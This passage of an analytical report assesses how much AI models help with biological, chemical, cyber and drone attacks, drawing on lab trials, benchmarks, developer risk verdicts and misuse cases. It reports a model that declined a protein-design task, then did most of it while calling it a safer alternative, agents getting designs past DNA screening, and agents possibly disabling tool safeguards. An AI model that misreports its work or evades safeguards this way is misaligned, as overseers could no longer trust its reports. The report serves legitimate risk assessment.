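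Reducing the number of fatal errors from six or seven to four is real progress, but a procedure with four fatal errors still fails. It becomes more useful if its author can find and fix the remaining errors in the laboratory, but the trial didn't test whether authors could do this. If each new model removes a couple of errors, the success rate could stay at zero for several releases and then rise sharply with the next. Counting errors gives earlier warning of such a jump than counting successes.

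Results did not improve steadily from one model to the next. People who used Claude Opus 4.5 in an earlier trial averaged 5.6 critical failures, fewer than people who used the newer Opus 4.6. The earlier group could spread their 16 hours over four days and the later groups had three, which may explain the difference. Chance may also explain it, because each group had only about ten people.

Anthropic also asked ten biologists with doctorates to use Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological agent. Outside experts judged that no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. The model sometimes elaborated on a participant's idea instead of pointing out that it wouldn't work. The 2025 laboratory trial had a similar problem, though the people misled in that trial did not have doctorates.

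Both of Anthropic's trials tested models on people with far more training than the novices at Active Site, so the results can't simply be added to the evidence on novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, and several specialists who tried Mythos Preview for Anthropic said it helped most with the subjects the user knew least about. One warned that this may be partly an illusion, because people are bad at noticing errors in subjects they don't know.

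### Why the results differ, and what would settle the question

The computer trial and the laboratory trial both used leading AI systems from mid-2025, including several of the same ones, so the choice of models doesn't explain the difference between their results. Chance is not a good explanation either, because the interval for a typical laboratory task ends at 2.62, just below the 2.63 where the interval for the computer tasks starts.

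The main reason is probably that a correct answer was enough to complete a task on the computer but not in the laboratory. There, the person also had to carry out the answer, notice when something went wrong, describe the problem well enough for the AI to help, and try again. A mistake at any of these steps could waste a week. The computer trial also gave credit for each correct answer, while the primary outcome in the laboratory required the same person to complete three difficult tasks.

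Professional scientists seem to have a similar experience. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory. This makes it harder to attribute the gap entirely to novices' inexperience with chatbots.

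Part of the gap comes from wrong advice, and that part should shrink as models improve. The part that comes from practical skill may shrink more slowly. A new trial could separate the two by adding a group that receives a correct written plan and no AI. If that group did as well as people with a 2026 model, the main benefit of the model would be its plan. If people with the model did better, the model would also be helping them deal with problems along the way, which is the kind of help that Amodei fears most. Another group using mid-2025 models could show how much of any improvement came from the newer models and how much from people getting better at using AI.

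The necessary trial size depends heavily on the outcome. The table gives the approximate number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect with a one-sided test at the 5% level, the kind Active Site used.

| Success rate without AI | Success rate with AI | Uplift | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6% | 9.4% | 1.42 | 1,200 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% | 2 | 250 |
| 6.6% | 19.8% | 3 | 80 |
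| 30% | 42.6% | 1.42 | 180 |

A trial with the same primary outcome would need about 2,400 people in two groups to confirm an uplift as small as Active Site's best estimate, which is unrealistic for work that occupies a laboratory for months. If the outcome were one that 30% of the control group could reach, such as completing a particular late step within a set time, 360 people would be enough. The team would have to choose that step in advance and show that it matters for a real project, because a large uplift on an easy step might not indicate any danger. Keeping full completion as a second outcome and running the trial for longer than eight weeks would also be sensible.

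A trial limited to novices would leave out the people who may benefit most from the newest models. Trained biologists would need harder tasks, because many can already do the standard ones, and harder tasks are more difficult to make both safe and realistic. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* therefore recommends starting pilots of expert trials now. It also recommends running laboratory trials about every six months. Active Site's results came out six months after the last session, when newer models were already on sale. According to the essay, the main obstacle is a shortage of skilled people to run such trials, more than a lack of money.

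Even a large trial with current models would measure only part of the danger. Active Site's participants had an easier job than an attacker in some ways, because they had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain dangerous materials, hide their work or connect the separate tasks into one process. But an attacker could work for longer and choose his own approach, and might be much more motivated than participants paid by the hour. According to GovAI's essay, nobody yet knows whether laboratory trials overestimate or underestimate the effect of AI outside the trials.

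## Which model capabilities matter most: tests without human users

Trials with volunteers take months, so before each release developers and outside testers mostly test the model alone, which takes days. These tests show what a model could contribute to a weapon project if somebody used it well, but they can't measure uplift because they leave out the person.

A capability matters most at a stage where projects usually fail. If people get through a stage 80% of the time without AI, perfect help makes the whole project 1.25 times as likely to succeed. If they get through only 5% of the time, perfect help makes it 20 times as likely. A high test score is therefore hard to interpret unless we know how often people fail at that stage without AI.

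### Gathering and ordering knowledge

Knowledge helps most with planning. Testers measure knowledge with sets of exam questions, many of which SecureBio produces. Three of its tests cover general molecular biology, laboratory work with human pathogens that could serve as weapons, and knowledge that only a handful of specialists have.

SecureBio ran all three on a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives results for 13 open-weight models, including the company's own, Beam.

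| Test | Questions | Score that beats the typical biologist | GPT-5.5 | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General molecular biology | 200 | 33% | 56.2% | 59.3% |
| Dangerous human pathogens | 100 | 31% | 64.7% | 61.0% |
| Rare expert knowledge | 96 | 14% | 53.2% | 47.9% |

The comparison is rough because SecureBio issued a new version of the pathogen test between the two dates, and the biologists often answered only the questions closest to their own fields. But these differences are too small to explain the gap between models and people. Even the weakest of the 13 open-weight models scored 48.3% on the pathogen test. Safeguards on closed models can no longer keep this kind of knowledge from someone who can download and run an open one.

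Most of the open-weight models also answer questions that SecureBio thinks they should refuse. In one of its tests, which contains 398 high-risk requests, Meta's Muse Glimmer refused 77.1%, Beam 64.6% and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B 61.3%. The other ten models refused 35.9% or less.

Refusals can make a model look less capable than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) describes GPT-Rosalind-6, a version of GPT-6 Astra that refuses fewer questions and that OpenAI offers only to approved life-science organisations. The two have identical weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. On a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and got 63.3% right, while Rosalind refused 9.4% and got 78.3% right.

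OpenAI tries to correct for this by also calculating a score that counts every refusal as correct. Rosalind scored 85% this way, above the 80% that OpenAI takes as a sign of High capability. The correction is cautious, since the model would probably have got some of the refused questions wrong.

### Troubleshooting failed work

Most laboratory projects go wrong somewhere, and the person has to find out why before trying again. Help with this eases the production stage.

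The best-known test of a model's ability to solve practical problems in virology laboratories is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. It has 322 questions, many of which include an image. SecureBio chose methods with both beneficial and harmful uses but left out overtly hazardous material. Each question describes a situation and lists several statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones.

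Expert virologists average about 22% on the test, even on questions within their own specialities. Novices with AI averaged 28% in the 2026 trial by Zhang, Knight and colleagues. The pre-release GPT-5.5 scored 52% on its own, making it the second model, after Gemini 3.1 Pro, to outscore every expert who had taken the test. SecureBio has since released a new version with 279 questions, of which 107 need no image. Reflection AI reports that on those 107, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4% and experts scored 21.1%.

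The scoring rule makes the gap look wider than it is. If every question had six statements and a person judged each one independently, someone who judged 78% of statements correctly would get about 22% of questions fully right, and someone who judged 90% correctly would get about 53%. On that assumption, experts misjudge roughly one statement in five and the best models one in ten, which is still a real advantage for the models but only a twofold difference in errors.

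A question test also leaves out most of what makes troubleshooting hard for a beginner. Whoever wrote the question has already noticed that something went wrong, described it accurately and listed the possible explanations. A beginner has to do all of that before a model can help, and then carry out the fix by hand.

There is some evidence that these omissions matter, and that a model can beat experts on the virology test without being a reliable adviser. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025. The best score on the virology test's text questions rose more than fourfold in that time, and OpenAI's o3 did twice as well as the experts. But in Active Site's laboratory trial in summer 2025, models of about the same age often gave novices advice that could not have worked.

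The test remains useful for tracking progress. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that its models went from performing below world-class experts to comfortably above them within a year. It also mentions a 2024 laboratory pilot in which eight people did basic exercises, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Both groups did surprisingly well, so the pilot found no uplift from Claude, but it also gave little support to the idea that novices can't do laboratory work at all.

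### Designing new molecules or organisms

Design comes before production and affects what kind of weapon is possible. It mainly concerns expert uplift, because a novice who can't make a known agent gains nothing from the design of a new one.

The first case to draw wide attention came in 2022, when researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug company, reported that a model for designing medicines had generated 40,000 molecules in less than six hours that it scored as highly toxic. Some were known nerve agents. The company made none of the molecules, so the toxicity of the new ones is only a prediction, and some may be impossible to make or too unstable to use. The finding may also matter less to an attacker than it seems, because known nerve agents are already deadly enough and difficulty with delivery held Aum Shinrikyo back.

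In 2025 researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used two AI models trained on genomes, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, 16 of the designs became working viruses that infected and killed *E. coli*. These viruses don't infect people, but they were the first demonstration that a model can design a whole functioning virus.

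Specialists did this in a well-equipped laboratory, and they had to make and test the designs to find the ones that worked. An attacker working with a dangerous virus would have to do the same, with far more risk of infection and discovery. A virus that works in a dish also may not spread between people. The Soviet programme had thousands of scientists and still struggled to turn engineered organisms into weapons.

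Hindustan Times points out that a fairly small model trained on the right biological data can do this kind of design, so legal thresholds based on computing power could miss such a model.

General-purpose models are improving at related work. In OpenAI's own tests, the medicinal chemistry score rose from 28.9% for the previous version to 49.6% for GPT-Rosalind-6, and the success rate in analysing genomic data rose from 16.7% to 37.7%. The genomics test used a different set-up from the one customers get.

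Newer tests are meant to measure scientific judgement. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes two that OpenAI introduced in November. In one, a model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis, and its predictions are checked against 21 results that seven academics had not yet made public. In the other, it invents methods for prediction problems in computational biology, and the methods are graded separately for accuracy and novelty. Using private results is a good idea because the model can't have seen the answers in training, but 21 is a small sample. A model that guessed at random on 21 yes-or-no questions would get at least 14 right about one time in ten.

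### Running specialised tools as an agent

An *agent* is an AI system that plans a task, operates other software and acts on the results without asking a person at each step. Biological design tools are hard for non-specialists to use because the user has to choose the right tool, prepare its inputs, write code to connect it to other tools and interpret the output. An agent can do much of this, so it could make both planning and the computer-based part of production easier.

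The Frontier Model Forum's July 2026 brief, *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, separates two dangers. Agents might lower the barrier to entry by letting people without training use existing tools. They might also raise the ceiling of harm by helping experts design things that would otherwise be impractical. An agent could lower the barrier without advancing biology, just by sparing users from having to learn how the tools work.

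The brief also describes how agents could weaken existing controls. Some developers restrict who can use a biological tool or remove dangerous data before training it. An agent might reproduce part of a restricted tool from published papers and open-source software, or help a user restore an ability the developer removed. The Forum cites RAND experiments that suggest safeguards inside individual tools are unlikely to be enough, because agents may ignore or disable them. It recommends protecting the whole system, including the model, the tools and the suppliers of synthetic DNA.

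Most of this is expert opinion about what could happen, and the Forum calls its concerns preliminary. Measured results are narrower. SecureBio has three agent tasks in which models design DNA, try to get designs past the software that screens DNA orders, and write code for a laboratory robot. GPT-5.5 and other leading models beat the median human expert on these tasks.

Reflection AI ran the first two tasks on 13 open-weight models. In the design task, three models succeeded in every attempt that counted, and 11 of the 13 solved all ten problems at least once. Getting past the screening software was harder, with the best model, Kimi K3, averaging 46.2% and Beam averaging 27.9%. Each task has only ten DNA sequences, and three of the 13 models also graded the screening task. Nobody ordered or made any DNA, so the scores don't show that a supplier would have accepted an order or that the designs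 would have worked.

Refusals are less clear-cut for agents than for chatbots. GPT-5.5 refused, at least in part, 23% of the time on the screening task, but SecureBio found that it usually submitted a partly correct answer anyway. In another test, which involved designing proteins with biological tools, the model sometimes declined a task, proposed a safer alternative, and then completed most of the original task while describing it as the alternative. A developer that counted only refusals would have recorded these cases as successes for the safeguard.

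The robot task may be the most important because it concerns manual skill, which a chatbot can't supply. If an agent could run a whole project in an automated laboratory, the user might need little practice. OpenAI's November tests include a step in this direction. Turner reports that Sequitur Research, an outside group, asked GPT-6.2 Astra to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory and to design checks on its own results. But a simulation includes only the failures its designers thought of, and real cells can fail in other ways. Most attackers also have no robots, so they might have to use a commercial laboratory, where staff could ask what the work was for.

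### Planning and procurement

Planning and procurement cover the choice of target, schedule, suppliers and people involved. Few tests examine these capabilities without human users. The best evidence on planning comes from trials such as Amazon's, in which AI helped people revise the operational side of chemical attack plans but not the science.

Acquiring materials is a bottleneck, though attackers may not lack advice at this stage. Aum probably never had a harmful strain of the bacteria it tried to grow. A model can list suppliers and draft enquiries, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian procurement manager who used Claude for that kind of work on goods with both civilian and military uses. But a supplier of dangerous pathogens has to check who is asking, and a well-written email doesn't show that the sender is a legitimate laboratory.

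Models do well at finding people, which is one part of planning. In one test from Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (September 2026), a model had to work out which invented social media accounts belonged to the same person and how important that person was. A typical case contained about 37,000 words, which would take an analyst two and a half hours just to read. Claude Mythos Preview finished its assessment in about 11 minutes.

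In another test, models had to work out where photographs were taken. Mythos Preview's median error over 6,000 photos was 37 km. The best players of GeoGuessr, an online game about recognising places, have a median error of 151 km, but they play with a different kind of image. Models also used a week of posts from each of 1,697 Twitter users to try to find where they lived. For 135 of the users, at least one of six models came within a kilometre of their home, and Anthropic attributes 23 of those results to luck.

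These abilities are most useful for stalking, surveillance and targeting particular people. Most of that is ordinary misuse, however serious it is for the victim. Someone who wants to kill large numbers of strangers has little need to find a specific person.

### Carrying out an attack without a human

Each of the capabilities above helps with one or two stages of an attack. A model that can carry out an attack alone covers most of the stages. So far this applies only to attacks on computer networks, where planning, intrusion and data theft all happen in software that a model can operate directly.

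The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version later succeeded in 6 of 10.

With only ten attempts each, the improvement could be partly luck. If the two versions were equally good, the newer version would still lead by at least that much nearly one time in five. The more important change is that a model finished at all. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that succeeded at each step 90% of the time would finish the whole attack only about 3% of the time. Finishing 30% of the time requires about 96% per step, and finishing 60% of the time requires about 98%. Small gains in reliability at each step can therefore turn a model that almost never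 completes an attack into one that usually does.

A simulation is still easier than a well-defended organisation, where staff may notice an intruder and shut the system down. In July 2026, however, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of a real company, Hugging Face, during a test. Neither result shows that a model could cause mass casualties. That would require a long enough and physically harmful enough attack on something like a power grid or a hospital network.

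Biology has no comparable test. OpenAI's Critical threshold includes a model that produces a biological threat from start to finish without human involvement, but the biology tests described above cover separate tasks on a computer or in simulation.

### Engineering conventional weapons

Anthropic's September tests also covered drones. The models wrote software to fly a simulated drone, tested it, and revised it using the kind of data an engineer would get from a test flight. Each trial allowed a fixed number of launches. In the main test, the drone had to hit a vehicle using only its camera and basic sensors. The table gives the share of launches that hit.

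| Model | Parked, easily visible car | Car moving at road speed | All nine settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 80% | 47% | 20% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 70% | 20% | 13% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 53% | 17% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 15% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5% | 0% | 0.7% |

No model could reliably hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, took evasive action or had decoys around it. Results were similar in two other tests. Most models could drop a simulated payload on a still target, but only Opus 5 regularly succeeded with a moving target in gusting wind, and it did so on just 28% of flights. Most could fly a route with a working satellite signal. When the signal disappeared near the destination, Opus 5 arrived within five metres about a third of the time. No model succeeded in the hardest setting with false signals.

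Anthropic regards these results as a lower bound, because the models had no internet access and no help from a human engineer. That is reasonable for the software, but the simulated graphics were much simpler than the real world, and a drone that works in simulation may fail in flight. An attacker would also need the hardware and explosives, and Anthropic expects materials to remain an important constraint.

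Flight software makes it easier to deliver a weapon, a step that most biology tests do not cover. The payloads in these tests represent something like a grenade, so one successful flight would kill a few people. The capability is therefore a concern mainly for war, assassination and small attacks. It would become catastrophic misuse only if somebody used many drones at once or hit a target whose destruction harmed many others. None of the main company thresholds for catastrophic risk covers it, although Anthropic has added classifiers that block requests for weapons development.

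### What the developers conclude

Developers use results like these to decide which safeguards a model gets. In May 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stricter protections because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Two months later OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology and chemistry, also as a precaution, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm.

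Treating models as having reached a dangerous capability threshold began as a precaution and is now routine. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1, its threshold for help with known weapons, but not CB-2, its threshold for novel ones. According to its *Transparency Hub*, Anthropic also treats the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities. A few months earlier it had judged, with some uncertainty, that Sonnet 5 gave limited uplift. OpenAI rates GPT-Rosalind-6 High in biology and chemistry because the model passed the indicative level in three of four tests when refusals were counted as correct answers. It gives both GPT-Rosalind-6 and GPT-6 Astra its highest rating, Critical, in cyber.

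Anthropic reached the same verdict on CB-2 for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes the reasons from the model's system card, the document that reports a developer's tests. Teams of experts had 16 hours to work with the model on one of two problems, one about viruses that infect bacteria and the other about rare earths. None of their reports has so far scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic also found that the model cited research that was only superficially relevant and overrated how original its ideas were.

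In the same exercise, graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for reports written with Opus 5.5. Sixteen hours is about two working days, so by the graders' estimate the model made people more than seven times as fast. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in time without it.

Whether this is dangerous uplift depends on the wording of the threshold. A sevenfold gain in speed could well have counted as significant help under the old text of CB-2. The present text requires a model to replace scarce experts, and a faster model doesn't do that if the resulting plans are unlikely to work. Given the score of 3 out of 10, Anthropic's verdict seems right. thezvi agrees but complains that Anthropic hasn't said what result would have changed its verdict.

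Reflection AI's rating of Beam as "Limited" for biological weapons is harder to accept. The rating means that the model adds nothing material to what comparable open-weight models can already do. Beam had the highest score of all 13 models on the pathogen test, at 61%, but four others were within a percentage point. This is another example of the shifting baseline, since each model in a long series could be a little better than the last and still count as Limited.

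Reflection AI concludes that neither Beam nor Kimi K3 gives novices material uplift, based partly on a five-hour planning exercise with 20 people who had no scientific background. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, and 17 of the 20 scored zero. The low scores suggest that novices get little from these models in five hours, but the exercise couldn't measure uplift because it had no group without AI. One person using Kimi K3 scored 56, which shows how much the score depends on the user.

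All these developers choose their own tests and decide what the scores mean, and a verdict of high risk costs them money or delays a release. Outsiders have a limited role. SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5 before its release, and MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* had to work from the public evidence. The review finds that Anthropic's verdicts on the CB-2 threshold depend heavily on exercises with human experts, and that the newest automated test for it dates from May 2026. Exercises with experts are more realistic than automated tests, but outsiders can't easily repeat them.

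Tests by outside groups can also contain errors. In October, OpenAI corrected a SecureBio test result in GPT-6 Astra's system card. The model had been able to search the web during the test of rare expert knowledge, while the models it was compared with had not. The correction lowered its score from 61.6% to 59.2%. The change is small, but nobody could have detected the error from the score alone.

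A cautious verdict also does little good if the safeguards it requires are missing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on 133 million chats with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. An attacker is probably less likely to be found among contractors than among the general public, but the company had promised this protection for models it considered potentially dangerous.

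### Ranking the capabilities

The table gives two rankings of the six capabilities, one by how much each would help an attacker overcome an obstacle that has stopped people before, and one by the worst damage each might make possible. Both rankings are judgements, and the evidence for several positions is thin.

| Capability | Stage it mainly eases | Rank by obstacle removed | Rank by worst damage |
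|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out an attack without a human | Nearly all stages of a cyberattack | 1 | 3 |
| Troubleshooting failed work | Production | 2 | 4 |
| Running specialised tools as an agent | Planning, computer-based production | 3 | 2 |
| Planning and procurement | Planning, acquisition | 4 | 5 |
| Designing new molecules or organisms | Choice of weapon | 5 | 1 |
| Gathering and ordering knowledge | Planning | 6 | 6 |

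Autonomous attack is at the top of the first ranking because skilled labour is the main obstacle to a serious cyberattack, and in at least some tests models now supply that labour from beginning to end. There is no comparable evidence for any biological capability. Autonomous attack is lower in the other ranking because most cyberattacks cause financial losses and don't kill people.

Troubleshooting ranks second because biological projects have tended to fail at production, and beginners find those failures hard to understand. Models already have more knowledge of what goes wrong than most virologists do. They lack a reliable account of what happened in the laboratory, but may get one as they become better at interpreting photographs and video. Agentic ability could become more important than troubleshooting if agents learned to run whole biological projects in real laboratories, since that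 would also replace manual skill. Sequitur's test of GPT-6.2 Astra took place only in simulation.

Planning and procurement ranks fourth because AI does little to help attackers get materials, even though materials are a major obstacle. Design ranks fifth because designing a new agent doesn't help an attacker who can't make or deliver an existing one.

Knowledge ranks last because further improvement in it would add the least. Better knowledge would have helped in Active Site's trial, where 31 of 60 people with AI started one task with a plan that could not have worked. But models have since stopped making several of those mistakes, and open-weight models score nearly as well as closed ones. Someone who compared today's models with internet search alone, ignoring every model already released, could reasonably rank knowledge third.

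The argument for the second ranking is that the first gives too much weight to novices, even though a few experts with a new weapon might account for most of the expected deaths. Design would then matter most, followed by AI agents that make design tools easier to use. The problems that keep design low in the first ranking also affect experts less, because they can make and test what a model proposes.

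SecureBio's conversations with GPT-5.5 give this view some support. The model tended to withhold practical details but offer high-level direction. SecureBio thinks that withholding the details probably limits uplift for novices, who need them, but that the direction may help experienced people find the critical step in a project or choose a design tool. Current safeguards may therefore work best against novices, who are the less dangerous group in the second ranking.

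The first ranking fits the present evidence better. The working AI-designed viruses came from a leading laboratory and infect only bacteria. Expert teams with the newest models still produce plans that graders consider unlikely to succeed. That could change quickly. If graders began to rate such plans 7 or 8 out of 10 for feasibility, design would belong at or near the top of both columns.

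## How people have misused deployed AI systems

Researchers who run trials and tests still have to guess what a real attacker would do with a model. Evidence of actual misuse comes mainly from police and prosecutors, who read the chat logs of people suspected of violence, and from AI companies, which investigate their own users. The police cases involve guns and explosives. The company cases are mostly computer crime, with some weapons projects and biological research. Anthropic has published many of the most detailed company cases.

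### Individual attackers

On New Year's Day 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a master sergeant in the US Army's Special Forces, blew up a Tesla Cybertruck packed with fireworks outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself just before the explosion. Fortune (2025) reported that seven people had minor injuries and the hotel was virtually undamaged. According to CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say*, he used ChatGPT to research how much explosive he would need, where to buy fireworks and how to buy a phone without identifying himself.

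The county sheriff, Kevin McMahill, called this use of AI a "game changer", but the questions Livelsberger asked don't really support that. An internet search would probably have answered most of them, and a soldier with his training was no novice. McMahill thought that Livelsberger had planned a more damaging attack and that the truck's steel sides had absorbed much of the blast. In notes that Fortune (2025) later described, Livelsberger called the explosion a stunt meant as a "wake up call". Since nobody knows how much damage he wanted to do, the low toll is poor evidence about how useful ChatGPT was to him.

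On 17 May 2025 Guy Edward Bartkus set off a car bomb at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. He killed himself, injured other people and destroyed the building. According to the Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*, records from an AI chat application show that he had researched powerful explosions that January.

Prosecutors say he also had human help from Daniel Park, who sent him about 180 pounds of a chemical used in explosives and paid for another 90 pounds days before the bombing. Park also spent two weeks at the bomber's home, where the two men ran experiments. Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz (2025), in *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs*, report that they had met in fringe online forums through a shared belief that people should not have children. Agents who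 searched Park's home found handwritten notes on explosives, according to Kyabram Free Press. The FBI said one resembled the recipe for the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people.

These are allegations from a criminal complaint. If they are true, Park acquired the materials, which a chatbot can't do, and his notes gave the two men a source of information independent of AI. The conversation with the chatbot was three days before Park arrived and almost four months before the attack. It may have helped Bartkus, but the published evidence doesn't show that the bomb depended on it.

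The role of AI is more disputed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people and wounded several others. Phoenix Ikner, a student there, has pleaded not guilty to murder. More than 200 AI messages are in evidence in his case, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026). A year after the shooting, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI. He says in CBS News' *Florida opens criminal investigation into OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged role* that ChatGPT gave the suspect "significant advice", including on what type of gun to use. The chat logs show that Ikner asked when the student union was busiest and whether three victims would attract media attention.

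OpenAI replies that ChatGPT gave factual answers that anyone could find in public sources, and that it did not encourage harm. PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* (2026) reports that the widow of one victim sued the company in May 2026. According to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over the shooting, partly by arguing that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of facts.

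Both sides may be right. Most of these facts are easy to look up, so the chatbot may have given him almost no more help than a search engine would have. But the questions look much more alarming together than one at a time, and anyone who had read them all before the shooting would have had good reason to call the police. The chatbot may have differed from a library or a search engine more in the missed opportunity to notice him than in the information it gave.

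The deadliest attack that anyone has linked to a chatbot took place in February 2026 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where eight people died. A lawsuit by the family of a wounded child makes the link, and its claims are not police findings. According to ASIS International, the suit alleges that ChatGPT gave the 18-year-old attacker guidance and acted as a trusted confidant. If a court accepted the second claim, it would point to a danger other than uplift, because a chatbot that strengthens people's resolve can lead more of them to try to kill even if it teaches them nothing.

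Chatbots are now so common that some attackers will have used one whether or not it helped. If 30% of adults used chatbots and AI had no effect on violence, investigators would still find chat logs in about 30% of cases. To show an effect, they would have to find that attackers use chatbots more than similar people do, or that attacks planned with AI succeed more often. These few cases can't show either. All of them involved weapons that people used for murder long before chatbots existed.

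### The 832 banned accounts

AI companies can find misuse earlier than police, who usually look at a suspect's chat logs only after an attack, and they can find more of it. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They left out banned accounts for which they had too little detail to classify what the user had done. They sorted the activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques.

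Most of the 832 users wanted help with preparation, and 560 (67.3%) used Claude to write malicious software. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, or moving from one computer to others inside a network the attacker has already entered. This stage has traditionally taken more skill because attackers have to adapt to whatever they find there.

The team also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding ratings for how threatening the user was, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. Traditional formulas multiply these ratings, so working malware with no victim yet would score zero. Adding them lets a company notice the malware before anyone uses it, but it also means that a high score, though a reason for concern, does not predict that an attack will succeed.

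The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% to 56.1% between the first and second halves of the year. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also found more users asking for help with work inside a victim's network, which better detection alone might not explain. The size of the change is easy to overestimate, because a small increase in scores can move many accounts into the medium-risk category. If the scores in both halves followed bell curves of the same width, a random account from the second half would outscore one from the first about two times in three, compared with half the time if nothing had changed.

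A user's technical skill was a weak guide to risk. Its correlation with the rest of the score was 0.28, so skill accounted for only about 8% of the variation. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, adds that the least skilled users used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

Anthropic attributes this to AI doing the technical work for people who couldn't do it themselves. That is plausible, and it would be novice uplift on a large scale. But the way the team chose the accounts could produce a similar result. If an account is investigated in detail only when its user is a skilled hacker or relies heavily on the model, unskilled people who made little use of Claude would be missing. Skill would then look less closely related to risk among the 832 than it is among hackers in general.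 The team also judged skill from what people did on Claude, where it can be hard to separate the user's ability from the model's.

### Espionage, data theft and fraud

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that a group used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to try to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic believes with high confidence that it was a Chinese state-sponsored group, and labels it GTG-1002. GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", the prefix Anthropic gives to the groups it investigates. Of these groups, only GTG-1002 is known to have received the maximum risk score of 100.

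People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each operation. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, including searching for weaknesses, writing code to exploit them and sorting the stolen data. If the total work stayed the same, the group's members did only a tenth to a fifth of it, so they could in principle have attacked five to ten times as many targets. The gain was probably smaller, because Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as a secret it had stolen, so they couldn't trust everything it told them.

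GTG-1002 used 30 of the catalogued techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It stood out because its members had built software that let the model move from one stage of an attack to the next without human approval. This is evidence of expert uplift, since a state-sponsored group could presumably have spied on these organisations without the model, only more slowly. It is weaker evidence that a beginner could have done the same.

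In September 2026 Anthropic described a series of thefts by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. They reached an airline's systems, which held tens of millions of passenger records. They broke into a business software supplier and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In another operation, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

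ShinyHunters was already known for large thefts before it used AI. AI apparently made its thefts faster and let the thieves work in computer systems they did not understand. In one case they went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours, though there is no figure for how long the same people would have taken without AI. The thieves also claimed that they could control the charging current of car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers. Anthropic reports this only as their claim, but if true, it would be the closest any of these thefts came to physical harm.

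GTG-20006 was a spying operation that Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian group. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and focused especially on military drones. It stole one manufacturer's complete software development kit for a drone's vision system, and more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. When security products detected the group's malware, AI agents automatically rewrote it, which in Anthropic's view shifts the burden onto defenders. A report Microsoft had published in July 2026 on one of the group's methods supports part of this account.

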